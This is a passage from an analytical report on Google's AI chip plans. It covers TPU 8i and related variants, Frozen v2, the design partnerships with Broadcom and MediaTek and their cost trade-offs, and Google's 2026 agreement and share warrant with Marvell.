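| DDR5 modules | 145 | 1,740 watts | 9,280 GB |

Ordinary DDR5 memory offers a lot of capacity for the money but needs about nine times as much power as HBM for the same bandwidth. Placing the processor near the memory reduces the power needed, and Ma and Patterson estimate that such designs get two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt. If that holds for DDR5, it would still use more power than plain HBM. A companion chip for Google would therefore probably need HBM or many low-power modules, unless Google accepted slower answers in exchange for more capacity. These figures are estimates for comparing designs, and Ma and Patterson don't test any device with a language model.

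The paper explains why the processor should be next to the memory instead of inside it. Circuits inside a memory chip get even more bandwidth per watt, five to ten times the usual figure. But each processor inside the chip can only reach a bank of 32 to 64 megabytes, so software would have to cut the example's cache into 500 to 1,000 pieces. A near-memory processor can handle 16 to 32 gigabytes, so two or three pieces are enough. Memory factories also produce slower and less efficient logic circuits than factories that specialise in logic.

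**Logic under the HBM stack.** Designers could add computing circuits to the base die, the bottom layer of every HBM stack, which connects the memory to the processor. Ma and Patterson expect this to give the same bandwidth as normal HBM at a half to a third of the power, because the data travels a shorter distance. The main difficulty is heat, since the circuits lie beneath a stack of memory and have little surface for cooling. One solution is to run them slowly, which attention allows because it needs few operations per byte. This logic would be part of the memory in the TPU's own package, so it fits less well with a report of a separate chip.

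The April interpretation that the chip is an LPU also still has support. LaPedus, who writes a newsletter on the chip industry, quotes KeyBanc analyst John Vinh as believing the July agreement includes a Google LPU codenamed Merope. An LPU's weakness is that its SRAM holds little data. The 384 megabytes of SRAM on a TPU 8i would hold only about 1,200 tokens of the example's cache. A large system can spread a cache over hundreds of chips, but Ma and Patterson note that Groq and Cerebras, which both built chips around SRAM, later had to add external memory because language models had become too large for those chips.

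Of these designs, a near-memory chip best fits the public evidence. It matches the name and The Decoder's description of the split, and the agreement Marvell disclosed in August includes "near-memory compute". A cache store or an expander would leave all the calculation to the TPU, so "processing unit" would be an odd name for either. The evidence is circumstantial, though, because journalists may have simplified the description and companies often choose names that reveal little.

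### Could Google do without one?

Google could also shrink the cache, which needs no new chip. The example model already does this by letting eight query heads share each set of keys and values. Without sharing, its 100,000-token cache would be 262 GB instead of 32.8 GB. In tests on TPU v4, *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* found that letting all the heads share one set allowed contexts up to 32 times longer. *LLM Intro Course* (Vary, 2026), a set of Oxford lecture slides, lists other methods, including compressed keys and values, sharing between layers, and attention that covers only nearby tokens.

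Vary also covers speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them at once. Each read of the cache then serves several tokens. If the large model checks four at a time, attention in the example rises from 8 operations per byte to 32. That is still far below Ironwood's 313, but correct predictions cut memory traffic per token by up to three quarters.

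These methods make a specialised chip risky, because Google's models may store much less per token by the time the chip reaches the data centre. Ma and Patterson mention a more radical possibility, a text generator that doesn't produce tokens one by one, which could make inference hardware much simpler. Some image generators already work this way.

However, demand for memory is also growing. Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, and agents collect documents, code and search results as they work, all of which goes into the cache. If Google cut the example's cache to a tenth, a 100,000-token conversation would need only 3.3 GB, but an agent that had processed a million tokens would again need 32.8 GB.

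## Why would Google want another inference TPU?

The new inference TPU in Liu's report can't be TPU 8i, because Google had already designed that chip and launched it three days after the report. Google was therefore planning another inference TPU before customers could use TPU 8i. It hasn't explained why, but its documents show which delays TPU 8i shortens and which it doesn't.

### What TPU 8i speeds up

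With the April 2026 launch, Google split its TPUs between training and inference for the first time, building TPU 8t for training. Tom's Hardware called the launch the first time Google had shipped two distinct designs at once, but the fifth generation also came in two versions. Vahdat writes that Google had anticipated the demand for inference several years earlier.

The table compares TPU 8i with Ironwood, using figures from Gupta and Mugazambi and from Vahdat.

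| Feature | Ironwood | TPU 8i | Delay it shortens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory on the chip itself (SRAM) | 128 MB | 384 MB | Fetching data from HBM |
| HBM capacity | about 206 GB | 288 GB | Passing data between chips when a model or cache doesn't fit on one |
| HBM bandwidth | 7,380 GB/s | 8,601 GB/s | Reading weights and caches for each token |
| Total link bandwidth | 9.6 Tb/s | 19.2 Tb/s | Moving data between chips |
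| Longest route among 1,024 chips | 16 hops | 7 hops | Waiting for messages from distant chips |
| Combining partial results | No dedicated unit | Collectives Acceleration Engine | Waiting for other parts of the chip |

TPU 8i has only 17% more HBM bandwidth than Ironwood. It would take 3.8 milliseconds to read the 100,000-token cache from the previous section's example, compared with 4.4 for Ironwood. TPU 8i therefore does little to ease the memory limit on decode, which may be why Google also wanted a separate memory processor.

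The larger SRAM helps when the data fits in it. Google sized it for the KV caches of reasoning models, and Vahdat says it keeps a model's "active working set" on the chip. For large models, that can only be true of many chips together, because a single chip would still fetch nearly everything from HBM. The 1,024 chips in a full system have 393 GB of SRAM combined. If the example's 70 billion weights took up 4 bits each, or 35 GB, the remaining SRAM would hold the caches of ten such conversations.

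The network is a bigger change. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer sends a token to the chips that hold its experts and then collects the results. Google's earlier layout is a three-dimensional grid in which every row loops back on itself. In a grid of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, the longest route is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. TPU 8i uses a layout called Boardfly, in which no chip is more than seven hops from another. Boardfly has four chips on a board, eight boards in a group and direct optical links between groups.

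A layer can't finish until its slowest message arrives, so the longest route matters more than the average. Suppose a hop takes half a microsecond and a message must cross the system and return in each of 80 layers. The grid would then add 1.3 milliseconds to every token, and Boardfly would add 0.6. On these assumptions, switching to Boardfly saves slightly more time than the faster HBM does. Vahdat admitted in TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency* (2026) that the default network of earlier TPUs favoured bandwidth over latency.

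The Collectives Acceleration Engine deals with a similar wait inside the chip. When several cores have each computed part of a sum, they must add their parts together before any of them can continue, a step called a collective operation. TPU 8i has one of these engines in place of Ironwood's four SparseCores, which handle irregular table look-ups. Google says this cuts the delay by up to a factor of five but gives no times, so the effect on a whole answer is unclear.

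Google also doubled the number of ordinary processors per server. These processors prepare data for the TPUs, which stall when the processors fall behind.

The advertised 80% gain in performance per dollar is an upper limit. Gupta and Mugazambi write that it applies particularly to large mixture-of-experts models that have to answer quickly, which is the work Google built the chip for. Other workloads may gain less.

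### Why one chip doesn't suit every job

Inference covers several jobs that strain different parts of a chip.

| Job | What mainly limits it | What helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Long prompts | Arithmetic during prefill | Computing power |
| Fast replies to one user | Reading weights and cache for each token | Memory bandwidth |
| Cheap bulk serving | Number of users per chip | Memory capacity and low power use |
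| Agents that make many short calls | Waiting time that recurs with every call | Low latency and fast host processors |

Google's two chips show how the first two jobs conflict. TPU 8t has about 25% more computing power than TPU 8i, while TPU 8i has about 32% more memory bandwidth. Take the example model again, with 4-bit weights and one user who sends a 100,000-token prompt. If each chip ran at its peak 4-bit speed during prefill and at its full memory bandwidth during decode, the times would be:

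| Step | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Read the prompt | 2.1 s | 2.7 s |
| Produce 100 tokens | 1.0 s | 0.8 s |
| Produce 1,000 tokens | 10.4 s | 7.9 s |

TPU 8t, the training chip, would finish first if the answer were shorter than about 210 tokens, so it would suit summarising a long contract in a paragraph. TPU 8i would be better for writing a program from the same contract. An operator could run prefill on one chip and decode on the other, but sending the cache across a 100 GB per second link takes a third of a second, which is most of the half second saved.

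Fast replies and cheap ones conflict as well, even on a single chip. During decode,

tokens per second for one user = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per step

With one user and an 8,000-token conversation, a TPU 8i reads about 38 GB per step and could produce roughly 230 tokens a second. With 96 such users, its memory is full and it reads 287 GB per step. Each user then gets 30 tokens a second, but the chip's total output is more than 12 times as high. A company that processes millions of documents overnight will want the full chip, while a programmer waiting for an answer will want the nearly empty one, which costs far more per token.

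Small delays add up for agents. An agent that calls a model 50 times in a row, with a half-second delay each time, spends 25 seconds waiting. Shorter network paths, faster host processors and quick access to a paused conversation's cache would reduce that wait, while more multipliers would not help much.

Google Cloud acknowledges that "one size doesn't fit all" in explaining why it rents out Nvidia GPUs alongside its own chips. Google's TPU customers have also become more varied. Vahdat counted nearly 100 in November 2026, including AI labs, trading firms, retailers and universities, some of which run TPUs in their own data centres.

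### Four systems from two chips

The two systems Google added on 9 November 2026 have narrower uses. TPU 8i Max is for very long contexts, and TPU 8tx is for confidential data. *Google unveils two new specialised AI chips to step up competition* (Kitson, 2026) gives 2027 as the launch year, citing Bloomberg.

TPU 8i Max combines two TPU 8i chips, which Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* calculates would give it about 17,200 GB/s of memory bandwidth and 768 MB of SRAM. Its HBM capacity is less certain. Dotson (2026), in *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family*, reports that the memory doubles, but Google Cloud promises only that the bandwidth does. If both chips keep their full 288 GB, the package holds 576 GB.

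That would help with very long contexts. Google's Gemini models accept up to a million tokens, and the example model's cache for a million tokens takes up 328 GB. This is too much for one TPU 8i but would fit in one TPU 8i Max, with room left for the weights. Reading it all would take 19 milliseconds per token, so the user would get about 50 tokens a second. Several TPU 8i chips could hold the same cache, but they would have to exchange results over the network in every layer.

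TPU 8tx uses the same silicon as the training chip and the Boardfly network, but its host processors are from AMD instead of Google's own Axion. Data is usually encrypted in storage and on the network, but a computer has to decrypt it to work on it. For governments and regulated companies, TPU 8tx keeps the decrypted data and the model's weights in a protected area of the hardware. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* suggests that Google chose AMD because its audited software for confidential computing runs only on x86 processors, which AMD and Intel make.

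Google is splitting its TPU range further, but both new systems recombine chips it already had. Google told Tom's Hardware that it can deliver specialised systems this way "in a matter of months rather than years". A Marvell chip would take years and need its own masks, test production and software. Google would have little reason to pay for one unless it did something that no package of existing TPUs could do. Nvidia's inference chip and a Google project called Frozen v2 are two examples of what such a chip might offer.

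### Nvidia's bet on on-chip memory

Nvidia paid Groq $20 billion to license the technology behind the language processing unit (LPU) it showed in March 2026, according to The Information. Marvell had worked on an early Groq chip.

An LPU keeps the model's weights in SRAM. This gives it far higher bandwidth than HBM, because data travels only a tiny distance and the chip can read from many small blocks of memory at once. By the formula above, a user's answer speeds up in proportion to the bandwidth. But SRAM takes up a lot of silicon, so a large model needs many chips.

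A hypothetical chip with 500 MB of SRAM and ten times the memory bandwidth of TPU 8i shows the trade:

| Example model with 4-bit weights (35 GB) | One TPU 8i | SRAM chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chips needed for the weights | 1 | 70 |
| Time to read all the weights | 4.1 ms | 0.4 ms |
| Upper limit for one user | 250 tokens/s | 2,500 tokens/s |
| Extra chips for a 100,000-token cache | 0 | 66 |

Each SRAM chip would hold about one layer of the model. A token would pass through all 70 chips in turn, and the links between them would add some delay. Only one chip at a time would work on a given user's token, so the operator would need at least 70 users at different stages to keep the whole chain busy. With 2-byte weights, the chain would grow to 280 chips.

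An operator could also split the model over 70 HBM-based TPUs so that each read only a small share of the weights. That would be fast too, until exchanging partial results took longer than reading the weights. But most of the expensive HBM would then sit empty or serve other users, whose caches would slow the answer again.

Such a chip would suit short conversations where speed is worth a high price, such as those with voice assistants or coding tools. It would be a poor choice for long documents, because a single 100,000-token conversation would nearly double the number of chips required. TPU 8i is a compromise between the two approaches. It has more SRAM than Ironwood but still keeps most of its data in HBM. If Google wanted answers several times faster for individual users, repackaging TPU 8i would not be enough. The analysts who expect an LPU from Marvell may have this need in mind, but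 Google has not announced such a chip.

### Frozen v2

Google is reportedly working on an even more specialised server chip, which would build the blueprint of Gemini, its main AI model, into the hardware. The Information described the chip in *Google Plans New ‘Frozen’ Chip to Run Its AI Models* on 20 July 2026, nine days before the Marvell agreement. Like the April report on Marvell, the article cites two people with direct knowledge of the matter. Google employees on the project expect the chip to serve 6 to 10 times more tokens per unit of power than the newest TPUs.

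A model's architecture is the plan of its calculations, including the number and size of its layers and the kind of attention it uses. Futurum's *Marvell Attaches Across Google's TPU Stack With a Warrant Vesting Toward $120B* (2026) says that Frozen v2 would fix the architecture in hardware but leave the weights changeable. Google could then load a retrained Gemini onto the same chip, as long as the new version kept the fixed parts of the architecture.

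An ordinary TPU must be able to run any model, so it uses time and power on instructions and on moving data through general-purpose circuits. If the order of the steps never changes, designers can lay out the circuits in that order. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, says the savings would come from doing fewer calculations and moving data shorter distances.

Leaving out the instructions would not be enough to reach the projected gain. Serving 6 to 10 times more tokens per unit of power means cutting the energy per token by 83% to 90%. Since the weights can still change, the chip has to read them from some kind of memory. If those reads used as much energy as they do now, even a sixfold gain would be possible only if they made up at most a sixth of today's total and everything else used no energy. Decode consists largely of reading memory, so Frozen v2 probably also needs a way to store or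 move the weights that uses less energy. The public accounts don't describe one.

The comparison also depends on the date. Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly developing 'Frozen v2' chip with Gemini's architecture* puts deployment in 2028 at the earliest. If the projection is relative to 2026 TPUs and Google doubles their efficiency again by then, as it says it did with the eighth generation, the advantage shrinks to three to five times. That would still be a lot for a company short of computing power. The Information reports that the shortage has caused tension inside Google and forced its cloud business to turn down customers.

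Frozen v2 is still an early project. Deccan Chronicle's *Google is Developing New Chip To Make Gemini More Efficient* (2026) reported in July that engineers were still deciding how much of Gemini to fix in hardware. Fixing more of it saves more power, but a new version of Gemini could then make the chip useless sooner. The Decoder's *Google's "Frozen v2" chip reportedly bakes Gemini's architecture directly into silicon* describes the project as a test run for specialised chips, with smaller production volumes than the TPU line.

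### The case against more variants

Models change faster than chips. Vahdat writes that "hardware development cycles are much longer than software". Google sized the SRAM in TPU 8i to fit the caches of current reasoning models, so a new attention method could make it larger than necessary or far too small. A general-purpose chip would lose some efficiency after such a change, but Frozen v2 might not be able to run the new model at all. Jouppi prefers a less optimised chip to one that soon becomes obsolete, which is an argument against specialising as far as Frozen v2 does.

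Each variant also costs money to design. The number of chips Google needs to recover that cost is

break-even volume = design cost ÷ saving per chip

At Google's scale, even a chip with a fairly narrow use could pay for itself. If a new design cost a hypothetical $500 million and saved a fifth of the price of a hypothetical $10,000 chip, Google would recover the design cost after making 250,000 chips. That is about 4% of Morgan Stanley's estimate for TPU production in 2027. A smaller company would find the design cost harder to justify.

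The cost of software is harder to estimate. Gupta and Mugazambi promise that the same code will run on Ironwood and on the eighth generation, because a compiler (a program that translates code for a particular chip) handles the differences. They also offer tools for writing code by hand for special units such as the Collectives Acceleration Engine, which engineers use when the compiled code is too slow. Code written for Ironwood's SparseCores must be replaced on TPU 8i, which has no SparseCores, and every further variant needs more tuning and testing.

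Finally, demand for each job rises and falls, and a specialised chip may sit idle when demand for its job drops. Suppose a general chip is busy 85% of the time and a specialised one does 30% more work per dollar while it runs. The specialised chip has to be busy more than about 65% of the time to do more work per dollar overall. Google lowered this risk with its eighth generation, since TPU 8t and TPU 8i can both train and run models. The shortage of computing power lowers it further for now, because almost any working chip will be used.

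General chips can also do very well at inference. Google sells Ironwood for both training and inference, and in the chip's first independent inference tests, SemiAnalysis found up to 50% better performance per dollar than with Nvidia's B200 and B300 GPUs. Google therefore doesn't need a new inference chip just to compete on price. The stronger reason to want one is the shortage of electricity. Where Google can't get more power, it can serve more users only by producing more tokens per watt.

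No source has shown which of these needs Marvell's inference chip would serve. SiliconANGLE's *Marvell shares jump 9.8% on Google chip design deal* (2026) suggests Marvell may help with future versions of TPU 8i. Futurum thinks a trial chip made for one model would suit Marvell better than Broadcom, whose strength is high volume, but it lists Marvell's role in Frozen v2 as an open question. Both are guesses based on a short description in Marvell's filing. Liu's phrase "a new TPU" fits a successor to TPU 8i somewhat better, because The Decoder describes Frozen v2 as separate from the TPU line. But a successor to TPU 8i would probably be a high-volume chip, and Liu's sources gave a quantity only for the memory unit.

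## Why did Google depend on Broadcom, and what did that cost?

Broadcom supplies TPU 8i, the current chip, so a successor would compete for work that Broadcom does now. Broadcom was Google's only TPU design partner from 2015 until MediaTek joined for the eighth generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*.

### What Broadcom brings to a TPU

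The SerDes circuits that link the chips are the hardest part to replace. A SerDes has to recover a clean signal billions of times a second from a wire that distorts it, and small variations in manufacturing can disrupt it. Engineers have to redesign it for each new manufacturing process and can't be sure it works until test chips come back from the factory, so a company that has done this for ten years has a big head start.

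On Broadcom's September 2026 earnings call, chief executive Hock Tan listed the company's other strengths, including connections between dies, experience in combining processors with HBM, and advanced packaging, according to Statement Dog's transcript, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. Tan also said that Broadcom consistently takes TPUs from definition to production faster than anyone else, and without a respin (a second tape-out to correct mistakes). The claim about respins means more than the claim about speed, because each respin adds months and Broadcom had no rival on TPUs for most of that time.

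Experience matters in packaging because one bad connection can ruin a whole package of expensive parts. If a package has ten parts and each one joins correctly 99% of the time, about 10% of packages will fail. At 99.9%, about 1% will.

Broadcom also has a strong claim on scarce supplies. It is one of TSMC's largest packaging customers, and it is preparing to make its own substrates, the small circuit boards underneath packaged chips, at a factory in Singapore. TrendForce's *Broadcom Targets $115B AI Revenue in FY27, Nearly 2X FY26* (2026) reports that Broadcom signed a memorandum with Samsung in July, reportedly worth more than $200 billion, to add a manufacturer besides TSMC. MediaTek, a newcomer, started much smaller, first booking 20,000 CoWoS wafers for its TPU work, according to Tom's Hardware, although that could grow to 150,000 by 2027.

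### Why Google can't switch halfway through a chip

If Google moved an unfinished TPU to another company, that company would have to replace Broadcom's SerDes with its own, which would differ in size, power use and timing. It would then have to rearrange the surrounding circuits, repeat the checks and design a new package. If the move came after tape-out, Google would also need new masks.

MediaTek's next TPU is expected to take about a year to go from first tape-out to shipment, with no change of partner. Investors expect the first tape-out in January 2027, a tape-out of the production design in the second quarter and shipments in early 2028, according to EconoTimes' *MediaTek-Linked Google TPU v9 Project May Ship in First Quarter of 2028* (2026). Google has launched new TPUs every year since 2023, so a chip delayed by a year would arrive at the same time as its successor.

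Even a small revision affects everyone who works on the chip. EconoTimes reports that changes to one part of this TPU, code-named Humufish, forced MediaTek to adapt its own parts and delayed its work by about three weeks.

Google can therefore realistically change partners only between chip generations. While a chip is in development, Google has little choice but to accept Broadcom's terms or argue about them.

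### The price dispute and Granite Redux

Broadcom had raised its chip prices by as much as 30% during the 2021 shortage, according to The Decoder's *Google may ditch Broadcom, build its own Tensor Processing Units by 2027*, and by 2023 Google and Broadcom had spent months in a standoff over TPU prices. In September 2023, The Information's *To Reduce AI Costs, Google Wants to Ditch Broadcom as Its TPU Server Chip Supplier* reported that Google executives had discussed dropping Broadcom as early as 2027. Google would then design the whole TPU itself and could save billions of dollars a year. The article attributes this to one person with direct knowledge of the effort. According to The Decoder's summary, Google put Broadcom's margin on TPUs at 70%.

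Google had been working since 2022 to replace Broadcom with Marvell on an advanced chip code-named Granite Redux, according to Reuters' *Google discussed dropping Broadcom as AI chips supplier*. The Next Web wrote in April 2026 that Google expected this chip to save it billions of dollars a year, which made the new talks look like a second attempt at the same plan.

That account appears to merge two projects. The Information's opening paragraphs link the billions in savings to designing TPUs in-house. Bloomberg's *Broadcom Falls on Report of Google Weighing AI Chip Replacement* (2023) separately describes the Marvell work as chips that connect servers to Ethernet switches, and The Decoder also calls them network interface chips. Granite Redux was therefore almost certainly a network chip rather than a TPU. The size of the savings also suggests that two projects were merged. The research firm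 Omdia estimated that Google spent $6 billion to $9 billion on developing and making TPUs in 2024, according to TechNode's *Google partners with MediaTek for next gen TPU shifting orders from Broadcom* (2025). A cheaper network chip could hardly save billions a year when the whole TPU programme cost that much.

Savings of that size are plausible for the TPU itself. If all of the $6 billion to $9 billion that Omdia estimated had gone to Broadcom at a 70% margin, Broadcom's gross profit would have been $4.2 billion to $6.3 billion. That is an upper limit on what Google could have saved in 2024, because Omdia's estimate includes Google's own development costs and Google would have had to pay for the engineering that Broadcom did, but even half of it would be more than $2 billion.

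On the day of the report, a Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that Broadcom was "an excellent partner", that "we see no change in our engagement", and that Google was working with "multiple other suppliers for the long term". These statements are consistent with executives having discussed leaving Broadcom, and with Google adding Marvell as a supplier.

Google and Marvell planned to introduce the network chip in 2024, but no public source confirms that they did. The April 2026 accounts of Marvell's earlier work for Google conflict and don't establish whether the chip was introduced.

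Google stayed with Broadcom, and in April 2026 the two companies announced an agreement through 2031. But Google took over more of the design work on one of its eighth-generation chips, with help from MediaTek.

### How MediaTek became the second partner

News emerged in March 2025 that Google was preparing to work with MediaTek on a TPU for production in 2026 but had not cut ties with Broadcom, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Google preparing to partner with Taiwan's MediaTek on next AI chip* (2025). MediaTek's reported role was limited to the input/output modules, which handle communication between the main processor and other components, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reportedly partnering with MediaTek for next-generation TPU production* (2025). Google chose MediaTek for its lower costs and good relationship with TSMC, according to TechPowerUp's *Google Teams up with MediaTek for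 Next-Generation TPU v7 Design*.

Dividing a chip into several dies makes this arrangement possible. If the SerDes circuits sit on a separate I/O die, Google can design the compute die and hire another company for the rest. MediaTek has its own SerDes, so Google does not need Broadcom's for such a chip. The I/O die is still demanding work. On TPU 8i, it even contains the Collectives Acceleration Engine, according to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

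Google's main motive for working with MediaTek was the price of memory, according to Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026). Broadcom usually does the whole job, including buying the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and adds 15% to 20% to the price of the memory. With MediaTek, Google buys the HBM itself. If the memory for one chip cost $2,500, Google would avoid a markup of $375 to $500 per chip, or $750 million to $1 billion on two million chips.

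The Next Web reports that MediaTek handles cost-optimised "e" variants at 20% to 30% lower cost, but it doesn't give a source or explain which costs it compares. Tom's Hardware cites a similar estimate from Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, who thinks that having two partners could cut the cost per chip by up to 30% compared with buying only from Broadcom. Nobody has published the prices Google actually pays.

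Memory alone can't account for a saving that large, because a $500 markup is only 4% of the price of a $12,500 chip. The rest would have to come from a lower margin on the other parts or from work that Google takes over. If Google takes over work, it would spend part of what it saves on the invoice on salaries for its own engineers.

The "e" in TPU names is confusing too. TrendForce once called MediaTek's first TPU the v7e. Counterpoint Research calls MediaTek's second the v8e, while EconoTimes calls it the v9. Google hasn't launched a TPU as v7e or v8e, so the letter is little help in identifying which current product is the cheap one.

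### Who builds TPU 8t and TPU 8i?

Broadcom supplies TPU 8i, the inference chip, and MediaTek works on TPU 8t, the training chip. Several outlets reported the reverse in April 2026, including Tom's Hardware and heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* (2026).

Counterpoint Research identified MediaTek's chip as TPU 8t on 29 April, a week after the launch. The next day, a UBS analyst put the same conclusion to Rick Tsai, MediaTek's chief executive, on the company's earnings call (MediaTek, 2026). Tsai didn't correct the analyst and said that whether the chip was for training or inference was secondary.

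In September, Tan said Broadcom had begun production shipments of TPU 8i ahead of "the MediaTek version v8t", which had started earlier. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* quotes the passage in full. Tan has reason to make a rival look slow, but he knows which chip his own company ships, so his statement settles which of the two is Broadcom's.

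The inference chip, TPU 8i, is larger than TPU 8t and has eight HBM stacks instead of six. The mix-up may have started with the assumption that the cheaper partner must be making the cheaper inference chip.

| TPU | Broadcom's role | MediaTek's role |
|---|---|---|
| First generation to Trillium | Only outside design partner | None |
| Ironwood | Supplies finished chips and racks | Disputed |
| TPU 8i | Supplies finished chips | None reported |
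| TPU 8t | None confirmed | I/O die and back-end design (the physical layout), with Google designing the compute die |
| Ninth generation | Developing future TPUs with Google | Reportedly the same work on the training chip |

TPU 8i Max and TPU 8tx reuse the silicon of TPU 8i and TPU 8t, so the same division presumably applies to them.

MediaTek's role in Ironwood remains disputed. Peddie (2026), in *MediaTek's AI bets diverge across markets*, credits MediaTek with the chip's SerDes die, and The Next Web also mentions MediaTek's involvement. These accounts are hard to reconcile with S&P Global's (2026) report that MediaTek expected its first custom AI accelerator to enter production in the last quarter of 2026, a year after Google opened Ironwood to cloud customers. The claim may come from 2025 coverage by TechPowerUp and others, which called the future MediaTek chip "TPU v7", a number that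 turned out to be Ironwood's.

Tan's comparison suggests that MediaTek took longer on its first TPU than Broadcom did on its latest, but it doesn't show that MediaTek was late. MediaTek told investors in April that the chip was on schedule and that it expected about $2 billion in AI chip revenue in the fourth quarter.

### How many chips pay for a second partner?

The break-even volume is again the extra development cost divided by the saving per chip, which here is the difference between the two partners' prices. Each price is the cost of making the chip divided by (1 − gross margin).

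If a chip costs $5,000 to make and Broadcom's gross margin is 60%, Broadcom would charge $12,500. With a 45% margin, the second partner would charge about $9,090, which is 27% less, so a difference in margins is enough to produce the reported saving of 20% to 30%. If the second design costs an extra $500 million, Google would recover that amount after about 147,000 chips.

Broadcom's accounts support the 60% figure. The transcript of the September call gives the chip division's gross margin as about 76%, but this must be a slip for 67%, because the same passage gives an operating margin of 61% and operating expenses of 6% of revenue. Custom accelerators brought in about $12.2 billion of the division's $20.8 billion in revenue. If Broadcom's other chips earned a gross margin of 75%, the accelerators earned a gross margin of about 61%. The accelerators include chips for other customers, so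 the margin on TPUs alone could differ.

MediaTek's gross margin was 46.3% in the first quarter of 2026. That figure covers the whole company, which still earned about half its revenue from phone chips, so it is only a rough guide to MediaTek's margin on TPUs. The table keeps the $5,000 and the $500 million but uses 46% for MediaTek's margin and three estimates for Broadcom's.

| Broadcom's margin | Basis | Broadcom's price | MediaTek's price | Break-even |
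|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Google's reported estimate, 2023 | $16,667 | $9,259 | 67,500 chips |
| 60% | Approximate result from Broadcom's 2026 accounts | $12,500 | $9,259 | 154,000 chips |
| 55% | Bajarin's estimate for partners that do the whole job | $11,111 | $9,259 | 270,000 chips |

The manufacturing cost is harder to estimate. Peddie puts MediaTek's 2026 revenue target for data-centre chips at $2.5 billion, and Counterpoint Research expects about 400,000 MediaTek TPUs to ship that year. That works out to $6,250 in revenue per chip, or a cost of about $3,400 at a 46% margin. Google buys the memory separately, so the complete chip may well cost more than $5,000. A higher cost favours the second partner, because the same margins then produce a bigger difference in price. At a cost of $10,000 per chip, every break-even volume in the table would halve.

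No public source gives the development cost. If it were $1 billion instead of $500 million, Google would need about 309,000 chips to recover it at the middle estimate. That is still less than MediaTek's expected shipments for 2026 and a small fraction of the nearly 5 million that Counterpoint Research projects for 2028. Considering volume alone, Google could easily justify the second partner.

### What if the second chip is late or slower?

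Delays are expensive because TPUs earn money quickly. If servers with Google's own chips pay for themselves in under a year, as Kurian said in Jay Liu's DIGITIMES article, a $9,259 chip earns at least its own price every year, or about $770 a month. If Google has no other chip to install in the meantime and still retires the late chip on the original date, a delay of a little over four months cancels the $3,241 saving.

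A slower chip also raises Google's costs, because Google has to buy more chips to do the same work, and each one needs its share of servers, power and building space. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) puts Google's total cost of owning an Ironwood at $1.03 an hour, or about $45,100 over five years of constant use. If the eighth generation costs about the same, each 1% of lost performance wastes $451 per chip.

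| Second partner's chip | Loss per chip | Saving left per chip | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time and just as good | $0 | $3,241 | 154,000 chips |
| Three weeks late | $533 | $2,708 | 185,000 chips |
| Three months late | $2,315 | $926 | 540,000 chips |
| Six months late | $4,630 | None | Never |
| 2% less work per hour | $902 | $2,339 | 214,000 chips |
| 5% less work per hour | $2,256 | $985 | 508,000 chips |
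| 10% less work per hour | $4,511 | None | Never |

A 26% discount on the chip is therefore wiped out if the chip does about 7% less work. This makes Google's earlier dependence on Broadcom look more reasonable, since overpaying for a chip that arrived on time and worked could cost less overall than buying a discounted one that was late or didn't work.

The estimated losses from delay are probably too high in one respect, since Kurian's payback figure is a best case and Google could fill part of a gap with extra chips from Broadcom. But Tan said in September that demand already exceeded what Broadcom expected to supply in 2027, so Broadcom may have few to spare. Peddie reports that MediaTek's next TPU will use EMIB-T, an Intel packaging method that offers a way around the shortage at TSMC. That brings a new risk, as Counterpoint Research warns that low yields or unprepared substrate suppliers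 could delay deliveries.

A second partner can also save Google money without shipping any chips, if the competition leads Broadcom to charge less. In the example, a cut in Broadcom's margin from 60% to 55% would save Google $1,389 per chip, or $2.8 billion on two million chips. Google would recover the $500 million after buying 360,000 Broadcom chips, however late the other design was. SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7* reported in November 2025 that competition from TPUs had saved OpenAI about 30% on its Nvidia fleet before it had deployed any TPUs. It is not publicly known whether Broadcom has offered Google a comparable discount.

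## What did Google and Marvell sign in July 2026?

On 29 July 2026 Google and Marvell signed a commercial agreement under which Marvell develops custom chips for Google. On 18 August Marvell gave Google a warrant, the right to buy up to 58,970,907 Marvell shares at $206.58 each until 18 August 2033. Google earns the right to buy nearly all of those shares by buying chips, so the warrant is a kind of discount, though its size depends on Marvell's share price. Marvell made the deal public on 19 August in its *Form 8-K* (2026), the notice that American companies file with the securities regulator after important events.

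### What the agreement covers

Marvell describes the work as a range of custom chip programmes that "attach to the TPU ecosystem", and names five types.

| Type | What it does |
|---|---|
| AI inference accelerators | Run finished AI models |
| Storage controllers | Manage reading and writing on drives |
| Network interface controllers | Connect a server to the data-centre network |
| Memory interface controllers | Connect processors to additional memory |
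| Near-memory compute | Processes data close to the memory that holds it |

The word "including" comes before the list, so there may be other types. The agreement is secret. In Marvell's *Warrant to Purchase Common Stock* (2026), the companies agree not to publish the commercial terms unless a regulator or stock exchange requires it, and even then Marvell must first try to persuade the regulator to drop the requirement. Prices, delivery dates and any minimum orders are therefore unknown. The warrant is public apart from some omitted schedules, and it is the best guide to the rest of the deal.

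According to Benzinga's *Transcript* (2026), Marvell's chief executive, Matt Murphy, told investors on the company's 27 August earnings call that the warrant covers programmes Marvell won over the past several years and is already carrying out, as well as new wins and possible future work. The deal is therefore wider than the April talks, and Google would probably have made some of the purchases without it. Murphy's statement also contradicts Malik's April claim that Google had previously bought only off-the-shelf data-centre chips from Marvell.

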